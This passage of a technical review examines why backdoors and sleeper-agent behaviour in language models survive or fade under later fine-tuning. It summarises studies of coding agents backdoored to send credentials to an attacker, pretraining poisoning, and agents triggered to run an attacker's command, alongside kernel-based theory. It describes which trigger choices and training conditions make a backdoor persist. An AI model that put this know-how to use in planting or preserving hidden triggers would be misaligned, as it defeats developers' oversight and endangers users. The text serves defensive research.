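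Other replications found backdoors much easier to remove. The Alignment Forum team tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary safety training removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. In a small replication described in a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), safety training reduced triggered bad behaviour from at least 95% to less than 1% at every model size tested. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. These models were small, and some probably had far less backdoor training than the original sleeper agents.

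### Erosion in coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through the kind of training a company might give a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands to fix software. The backdoor made the agent try to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The team planted it in three Qwen models with 1,000 training steps. They then gave each model 3,000 steps of supervised training on 5,000 records of agents fixing bugs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded successful fixes.

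The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 test cases.

| Model size | After planting | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training removed most of the backdoor, even though the training data was unrelated to safety and never included the trigger. Reinforcement learning then left the rest almost unchanged. In another test, with the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 cases that difference could easily be due to chance.

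Reinforcement learning might have eroded the backdoor too if the run had been longer or more aggressive, so this experiment doesn't show that the method generally spares backdoors. Its learning rate was 100 times lower than that of supervised training, and it ran for one-twentieth as many steps. By the rough ceiling used earlier for Adam, each weight could move 2,000 times as far during supervised training. The agents' ability to fix bugs also hardly changed during reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model, stayed at 6.7% in the smallest model and fell slightly in the largest.

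Reinforcement learning may also strengthen what is left of a backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the rate with an early trigger rose from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model. This increase is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test cases, but it comes from a single run. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight increase in triggered vulnerabilities in one configuration, which they suggested was due to either noise or the model's growing ability.

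The choice of data can make a large difference. In that earlier version, after the same number of supervised steps, the backdoor still worked 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The earlier version used some of the same material to plant the backdoor, to train the model afterward and to test it. But the planting data and later training data had only two complete records in common, so it is unclear why the results differed so much.

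Another 3,100 steps of training on the same data also had little effect, lowering the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to new records, the rate fell to 2% after a further 3,100 steps, but it was still 16% after a shorter run on the old ones. The new records came from failed attempts to fix bugs and the old ones from successful attempts, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, the number of training steps is evidently a poor measure of how thoroughly a developer has removed a backdoor.

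The largest model is a questionable test of how size affects durability, because planting the backdoor damaged it badly. The share of problems it solved in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the later training did not restore its ability.

### What the later training contains

Training on clean data unrelated to the backdoor tends to remove it slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, then continued training it on harmless instructions. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, but only after 100,000 examples. They also trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. More pretraining on clean text weakened this backdoor slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the clean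 training weakening the backdoor by about the same amount.

Training that directly opposes the backdoor's behaviour can weaken it much faster, even when the examples don't contain the trigger. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples substantially weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 it worked less than 30% of the time. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

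Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between backdoors that they planted during pretraining. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% malicious. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which could leak private instructions, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. They then trained the models to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The first two backdoors persisted, and the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. The third, which safety training directly opposes, did not measurably make the models less safe, though its trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer, so a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

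These results suggest that later training removes a backdoor faster when it changes the model's answers to prompts without the trigger in a way that conflicts with the backdoored behaviour. For example, refusing harmful requests conflicts with complying with them, and answering in English conflicts with switching to German. Pirate training also changes the model's answers to prompts without the trigger, while ordinary safety training mostly trains a sleeper agent to give answers much like those it already gives. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Llama model that kept its backdoor through pirate training. The next section covers whether overlapping gradients can explain the pattern.

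Backdoors are often easy to remove when developers know the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. For example, one trigger switched the output to French, another switched it to capital letters, and a third made the model write a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the team continued pretraining for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples (about 200, alongside some 20,000 without it) and followed by the normal continuation. This generally suppressed the backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same 20 steps without triggers left the backdoors intact.

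This is the fairest comparison with harmful fine-tuning, which also targets the behaviour directly, and it shows that backdoors can be fragile too. Removing the backdoor took a few hundred samples, more than the ten that seriously damaged refusals but far fewer than the 100,000 that Souly and colleagues needed without the trigger.

Removing one backdoor can also weaken others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing the backdoors that changed upper and lower case. Removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence backdoors working almost every time, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others.

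Defenders could exploit this by planting a backdoor of their own and then removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of experiments. The original persisted fully in about 15% and partly in 10%, and in 19% its trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the original never persisted.

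The team then trained the models to ignore the second trigger and complete the user's task normally. In 21 of 22 runs, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%, even though the training never used the original trigger. Training the model to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action succeeded in 14 of 18 runs. Measurements of the models' internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger after the harmful action had stopped. As with pirate training, good behaviour after the trigger doesn't prove that the model has lost everything it learned about the trigger.

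### Model size and the way the backdoor was planted

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors survive when the malicious documents are mixed with far more clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues did not give these models safety training afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoors would survive it.

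Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch with 0.1% malicious data, then turned them into command-line agents through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger, which was either a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a user's computer or a rare string of characters. The table shows the success rates after all the training, where a success means that the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts.

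| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, the rate for the file path was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the later stages barely changed it.

It is unclear why the rates rise with model size. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better initially, or they may have retained it better later. The rates just after pretraining can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. The backdoor appeared only after supervised fine-tuning taught them that format, so in this case clean training brought out a behaviour that earlier tests would have missed.

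Other studies don't show a consistent effect of model size. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but saw no clear pattern for the others. The results of the Alignment Forum replication showed, if anything, the reverse. Larger models seem to learn rare associations from pretraining data more easily, but it is less certain that a backdoor of the same initial strength lasts longer in a larger model.

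How a backdoor is planted can matter as much as model size. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, changing the trigger from a file path to a rare string cut the final success rate from 92.7% to 10.5%. Keeping the file path but writing the malicious documents differently cut it to 3.2%. Results also varied with the random settings of each run. The 10.5% is an average over three runs, one of which ended at 20.0%.

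Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor with three mixtures of clean and malicious data. All three versions of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but they weakened at different rates under clean training. One weakened faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so the early decline was a poor guide to how long a backdoor would last. Backdoors may also last longer when a model has several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model, adding a new one erased 36% of the originals, compared with 56% when there was a single original.

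### What counts as survival

Researchers also use different standards for survival, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after safety training. Hu and colleagues allow 32 attempts, which also makes survival easier to show. If every prompt had an 8% chance of setting off the command on each attempt, that would be enough to produce their 92.7%. If the chance varied between prompts, the average would have to be higher. Zhan and colleagues allowed only one attempt per test case and took the model's most probable output, so their 7% and 20% are not comparable with the 92.7%.

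The better standard depends on the purpose. An attacker who can try many times may need only one success, so a company should not treat a backdoor that works 7% of the time as harmless. But for a theory of fine-tuning, a fall from 100% to 7% is a very large change, and saying only that the backdoor survived would be misleading.

The comparison with refusals also depends on what counts as survival. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, half of Llama-2's answers to harmful requests still scored below the maximum for harmfulness, so by the loosest standard its refusals survived too.

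## Can the linear model explain why backdoors last?

If safety training leaves out a backdoor's trigger, the training gradients may overlap too little with the backdoor's gradients to remove the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it on their backdoored coding agents.

### Strength and compatibility

Let p be the probability that the model gives the attacker's command after the trigger, and let the backdoor loss L be the average of −log p. Let G_b be the gradient of this loss, and G_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of gradient descent on the clean data, with learning rate η, changes the backdoor loss by about

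−η G_b·G_c

The clean step strengthens the backdoor if G_b·G_c is positive and weakens it if G_b·G_c is negative. Zhan and colleagues therefore expect survival to depend on two properties of the model before clean training, the backdoor's strength and gradient compatibility. Strength is −log L, apart from a tiny constant. Gradient compatibility is G_b·G_c/‖G_b‖, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient.

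It is easier to see why strength matters if we give the backdoor a margin, as we did for refusals. Let m be the log of the ratio between the probability of the command and the probability of anything else. When p is close to 1, L is about e^(−m), so the strength is roughly the margin itself. The gradient of L is then about −L∇m, and the change in the margin is

Δm ≈ −η ∇m·G_c

L cancels out. In a linearised model, the gradient of the margin, ∇m, stays constant, so clean training reduces the margin of a strong backdoor as fast as that of a weak one. The strong backdoor lasts longer because it starts with a larger margin. If clean training lowers the margin by 0.01 per step, a margin of 10 lasts for 1,000 steps and a margin of 14 lasts for 1,400.

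The table shows both properties before clean training and how often the trigger still worked after 3,000 steps of clean supervised training. Compatibility was measured on a separate set of clean records.

| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | Trigger success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

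A strength of 10.9 means odds of about 54,000 to one in favour of the command. Compatibility was negative in all three models, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training weakens their backdoors. The model with the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility kept the most of its backdoor behaviour. But three models are very little evidence, and the gap between 8% and 7% comes from a single test case.

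Zhan and colleagues got better evidence by putting many variants of one backdoored model through the same clean training, at least twice each. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the trigger worked 23% of the time after this training in the weakest and up to 95% in the strongest. Among variants of nearly equal strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

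The team could hold each property only roughly constant while varying the other. It also ran these tests on an earlier version of its data, in which the examples used for planting the backdoor and for later training partly overlapped. It measured the gradients only before clean training, so the formula strictly applies to just the first of 3,000 steps.

With a compatibility of zero, the first clean step should leave the backdoor loss unchanged, yet the weakest variants ended at 23%, presumably after starting much higher. Their compatibility was not exactly zero, and the effect of a slightly negative value could add up over thousands of steps. The clean examples might also have had overlaps that cancelled at first but stopped cancelling as the model learned some examples faster than others. Both explanations are consistent with a fixed kernel. Changing features could also have caused the drop,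 and the experiment can't tell these causes apart.

### Errors on the clean data

The clean gradient G_c is the model's prediction error on the clean data multiplied by the gradients of its logits. Clean training can therefore leave a backdoor intact either because the trigger makes a prompt's gradient very different from those of the clean data, or because the model already predicts the clean answers so well that G_c is small.

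Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, used the tangent kernel to analyse how later training makes a classifier forget a backdoor. They expand the network around its backdoored weights and assume a squared-error loss with a small penalty λ on movement. Let X be the inputs of the new training set and r the list of the model's errors on them before training. Training on this set changes the output for a triggered input x by

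K(x, X)[K(X, X) + λI]⁻¹ r

Here K is the tangent kernel and I is the identity matrix. Halving every error halves the change in the backdoor, and if the errors are all zero, the backdoor doesn't change, however much the inputs overlap. This explains why fine-tuning an accurate classifier on clean, correctly labelled images may hardly affect its backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting on any input, because they make r as large as possible. The formula doesn't support this in general, since large errors can cancel. Suppose two training images overlap equally with a triggered image. If we relabel one from cat to dog and the other from dog to cat, their effects on the triggered image cancel, whereas relabelling only one would have an effect.

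The size of the errors did matter in their experiment. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 until it was 92% accurate and its trigger worked 99% of the time. They then trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images, with random wrong labels on 100 to 1,000 of them. The more labels were wrong, the further accuracy and trigger success fell, until both were almost zero.

The replication of *Sleeper Agents* on the Alignment Forum contains a similar comparison for language models. Ordinary safety training and pirate training used the same kind of prompts without the trigger, and differed mainly in the answers. At the first token of an answer, the model's only input is the prompt, so the starting kernel is the same. The prediction error is small for a normal answer and large for a pirate's. The linear model therefore correctly predicts that pirate training works better, though pirate training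 failed in one of the five models, which suggests that large errors are not always enough.

Small errors may also explain why repeating the same clean data barely weakened Zhan and colleagues' backdoor further. By the end of the main run, the model had trained on the 5,000 records nearly five times, so its errors on them were probably small. New records weakened the backdoor much more. They would have produced larger errors, though they may also have overlapped differently with the backdoor.

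### What the kernel leaves outside the clean data

Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, show where a fixed-feature model would store a backdoor. Take a kernel model that fits its clean training data exactly, and add one malicious example with input x_p and label y_p. Let φ(x) be the features of an input, which for the tangent kernel are its output gradients. The prediction f for a triggered input x_a then changes by

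[φ(x_p)·(I − P)φ(x_a)] / [φ(x_p)·(I − P)φ(x_p)] × (y_p − f(x_p))

P is the projection onto the span of the clean examples' features, so I − P keeps only the component orthogonal to that span. The model has to learn the malicious example without changing its answers on the clean ones, so its weights can change only in directions orthogonal to the clean examples' features.

Hayase and Oh studied how attackers plant backdoors, not how long backdoors last, but their formula implies that more training on clean data of the same kind could never remove a backdoor in a strictly fixed-feature model, because it moves the weights only within the span of the clean data's gradients. It is harder to explain with this model why clean training so often erodes backdoors. Either the new data has gradients outside that span, as fine-tuning data for a different task probably would, or the features have changed.

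In Hayase and Oh's experiments, the kernel only roughly predicted how malicious images would affect a real network trained to distinguish trucks from deer. With one malicious image, the kernel predicted that the trigger would work 85% of the time, but it worked 11% of the time. With thirty, the prediction was 96% and the actual rate was 91%.

The choice of kernel also mattered a great deal. Ten images chosen with the kernel of an already trained network had a 72% success rate in the real network, compared with 23% for the infinite-width kernel and 11% for the kernel at random starting weights. The kernel must therefore have changed a lot during training from scratch. This is mildly encouraging for a linear model of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also starts from trained weights.

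### What fixed features rule out

A fixed-feature model can learn a backdoor only if some existing feature responds to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked this out exactly for a single artificial neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The squared term is a feature that measures how far the input x extends in the direction u. If u is at right angles to the trigger, training gives this feature a weight β of exactly zero, and the model is a linear classifier. It can still learn the backdoor through w·x, but when the malicious share of the data falls by a factor of 100, it needs a trigger 10 times as strong to keep the same success rate. If u points along the trigger, the model needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. In a test on handwritten digits with 1% malicious data, the same trigger worked 97% of the time with the matching feature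 and 15% without it.

Seddik and Seddik describe this as the difference between lazy training and feature learning. But in the exact version of their model, u stays fixed in both cases, so the output is linear in the weights that training adjusts. The result shows the value of already having a feature that matches the trigger. A pretrained language model may well have one, particularly if the trigger is a year or a file path, and lazy fine-tuning could then plant a backdoor quite easily. The analysis doesn't cover how long a backdoor lasts.

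Adversarial training sometimes made the sleeper agents better at recognising the exact trigger. This is the most suggestive evidence that their features changed, but a linear model with a fixed kernel can produce the same effect. Suppose the exact trigger starts with a backdoor margin of 8 and a similar phrase with a margin of 2. Training the model to behave normally after the similar phrase lowers that phrase's margin by 4 and, with a relative overlap of 0.75, the exact trigger's by 3. The margins are now −2 and 5, so the model misbehaves only after the exact trigger.

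Souly and colleagues observed something like this without any adversarial training. After they planted their German backdoor in Pythia, phrases that looked like the trigger sometimes set it off too. With further pretraining on clean text, Pythia quickly went back to continuing nearly 100% of these phrases in normal English, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. If clean text lowers all the margins together, the similar phrases should stop setting off the backdoor first, because their margins started lower.

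Stronger evidence against fixed features would be two phrases that had the same gradient before training but whose outputs then changed by different amounts, since a linearised model must change its outputs on both equally. It would also be evidence if the margin rose on the exact trigger while the model trained only against similar phrases whose gradients overlap positively with the trigger's. Both tests need the starting gradients as well as the margins, and success rates can't replace these measurements.

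*Selective Amnesia* reports a result that is harder to explain with a fixed kernel. Zhu and colleagues made backdoored classifiers forget by training them on clean images with wrong labels, then retrained them on other clean images with the right labels. Accuracy recovered almost completely, but the backdoor did not return. In a linearised model, both rounds move the weights only along gradients of the logits on clean images. If the second round restored the original logits on clean images in general, the total change in the weights would be at right angles to all those gradients. Because that change is also a combination of the gradients, it would have to be zero, so the weights would return to their original values and the backdoor would work again.

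Zhu and colleagues attribute the one-sided recovery to the low similarity between clean and triggered images. But the wrongly labelled images were also clean, so low similarity should have protected the backdoor against the first round too. A fixed kernel could still fit these results if retraining restored the labels but not the exact logits, which is quite possible because the team stopped once accuracy reached 97% of its original value.

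Pirate training gave the opposite result. When the Alignment Forum team trained its pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the hostile phrase returned, as the linear model would predict.

### Comparing like with like

In the usual comparison between fragile refusals and durable backdoors, both the behaviour and the later training data differ. The later data target refusals directly but seldom target backdoors.

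The table separates the behaviour from the data. The refusal results come from Qi and colleagues' work on Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the backdoor results come from Bouger and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Later data pair the eliciting inputs with the opposite answer | Later data leave those inputs out |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | Ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50% | About 50,000 harmless examples raised it from 0.3% to 16% |
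| **Backdoor** | 20 steps with about 200 triggered samples generally suppressed it | The same 20 steps without triggered samples left it intact |

The results in each row come from the same model, and in both rows the behaviour was far more fragile when the later data targeted it. The well-known contrast is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which also differ in whether the later data targeted the behaviour, so much of the contrast may come from this difference in the data.

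The rows are harder to compare because the models, training methods and measures of success all differ. The difference between ten examples and 200 samples suggests that refusals are more fragile, but Bouger and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work. However, all their triggered samples contained the same three-word trigger that they later tested, whereas the ten harmful examples had to affect requests that the model had not seen in training. Some of the gap between refusals and backdoors could therefore be real.

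Other researchers have also trained directly against triggers they knew. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) pairs triggered prompts with the correct answers to the same prompts without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) doesn't need correct answers. It trains the model on triggered prompts to match the predictions that a frozen copy of the backdoored model makes when the trigger is removed. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also assumes that the defender knows the trigger, but edits the weights directly.

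Results in the bottom right of the table vary most between studies. One early backdoor disappeared quickly under clean training. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters on ordinary text. The trigger worked 97% of the time before this training. It worked 6% of the time after training on books (the same rate as in the original pretrained model), 13% after web pages and 37% after Wikipedia articles. Planting the backdoor for longer didn't seem to change the number of steps needed to remove it. This fits poorly with the idea that stronger backdoors last longer, although extra planting may have added little to the margin once the backdoor worked reliably.

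The presence of the eliciting inputs in the later data is only a rough proxy for gradient overlap. The harmless examples that He and colleagues selected weakened refusals as much as harmful ones did, and Souly and colleagues weakened their German backdoor without using its trigger. Both results fit the linear model, which only requires that the examples' gradients overlap with those of the eliciting inputs and that the language model assigns low probability to the examples' answers.

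Bouger and colleagues examined overlap more closely by testing whether training against one backdoor removes another. For each part of the network, they measured how much the activations on triggered prompts changed when they removed that trigger's backdoor directly, and how much they changed on the same prompts when they removed a different backdoor instead. The more similar the two patterns of change were, the less often the untargeted trigger still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly. This supports the idea of overlap, but the team compared activations during and after training, not gradients before it, so the measure explains the result only after the fact.

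The untargeted backdoor typically kept working until the two patterns were fairly close, then failed abruptly. The team describes this as a threshold. We would also expect an abrupt failure if a large margin shrank steadily and crossed zero, because the model always chose its most probable next token.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed-sentence backdoors survived when the others were removed because they rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. The linear model offers a simpler possible explanation, which is that a fixed sentence is easy to learn and so may start with a larger margin. Removing it would then take a larger change to the model, which would also reduce smaller margins to below zero. The team didn't report the margins needed to test this.

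### Elasticity and wrappers

Two other theories of why safety training is fragile also have consequences for backdoors. One is elasticity, which Ji and colleagues proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They argue that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs, and that the more deeply developers align it, the faster it returns toward that distribution when later training reverses the alignment. They derive this by treating training as data compression. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the pretraining data influence the model's behaviour much more than the alignment data because they vastly outnumber them.

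Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose the other theory in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Using tasks with exact artificial rules, they found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities, but usually adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. Further training on a task that needs a wrapped capability can restore it within a few gradient steps. They warn that developers can accidentally remove a safety wrapper, even by fine-tuning on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

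Neither theory was designed for all four cases in the earlier table, so the predictions for backdoors below are extensions of the original claims.

| Case | Linear model | Elasticity | Wrapper | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, targeted | Fast loss | Fast loss, especially after deep safety training | Loss within a few steps | Fast loss |
| Refusal, not targeted | Loss if the new data overlap and have improbable answers | Gradual return to pretrained behaviour | Loss if the new task needs the wrapped capability | Almost no loss to severe loss, depending on the data |
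| Backdoor, targeted | Fast loss | Fast loss | Loss within a few steps | Fast loss |
| Backdoor, not targeted | Survival if overlap or errors are small, and for longer if the backdoor is strong | Gradual loss, fastest for the most deeply planted | Survival unless the new task disturbs the wrapper | Anything from full survival to near-complete loss, with stronger backdoors usually lasting longer |

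All three theories predict that the behaviour will be lost quickly when the later data target it, so we can't use the left-hand side of the earlier table to distinguish between them. The other two cases are more informative.

Elasticity is weakest at explaining backdoors that developers plant by fine-tuning and don't target later. Like refusal training, planting such a backdoor moves the model away from its pretrained behavior, so the model should also spring back from it. This happened with the GPT-Neo backdoor, and the model's accuracy on its task also moved back toward the pretrained level. But Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived better, and the Alignment Forum team generally found that more planting made removal harder. These results are the opposite of what we should see if depth of training affected backdoors as Ji and colleagues say it affects alignment. However,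 their claim about speed covers only training that reverses the alignment, so the results count against extending the theory to backdoors more than against the original theory.

For refusals, elasticity and the linear model give similar accounts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* finds that the examples with the largest gradients, where the model's predictions are furthest from the targets, do the most to pull the model back. In the linear model, these are the examples with the largest prediction errors. A deeply aligned model also refuses with more certainty, so its error on a compliant answer is slightly larger and it changes slightly faster at first.

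The two theories could make different predictions about what happens next. In the simplest linear model, with one margin and one kind of training example, how fast the margin falls depends only on its current value. So if two language models get the same fine-tuning, the one that starts with the larger margin can lose that advantage but can never end up less safe than the other. If deeper alignment regularly left models less safe after the same harmful fine-tuning, a single margin with a fixed kernel could not explain it.

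The wrapper theory explains durable backdoors better than elasticity does. On prompts without the trigger, a sleeper agent already uses its normal capabilities, so ordinary training should leave the wrapper that responds to the trigger unchanged. The theory could also explain why the hostile phrase returned after pirate training, if the pirate style was a second wrapper on top of the first. But the theory doesn't specify which unrelated tasks will disturb a wrapper. Without a way to measure that, it fits both the backdoor that vanished from GPT-Neo and the ones that survived in the sleeper agents.

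Researchers could use the linear model to make the missing measurement, since a small movement in the weights might be enough to add or remove a thin wrapper. They could compute the overlap between a planned training set and a known backdoor, fine-tune on that set, and check whether the margin fell by the predicted amount. Zhan and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared the starting gradients with final success rates, not with the change in the margin.
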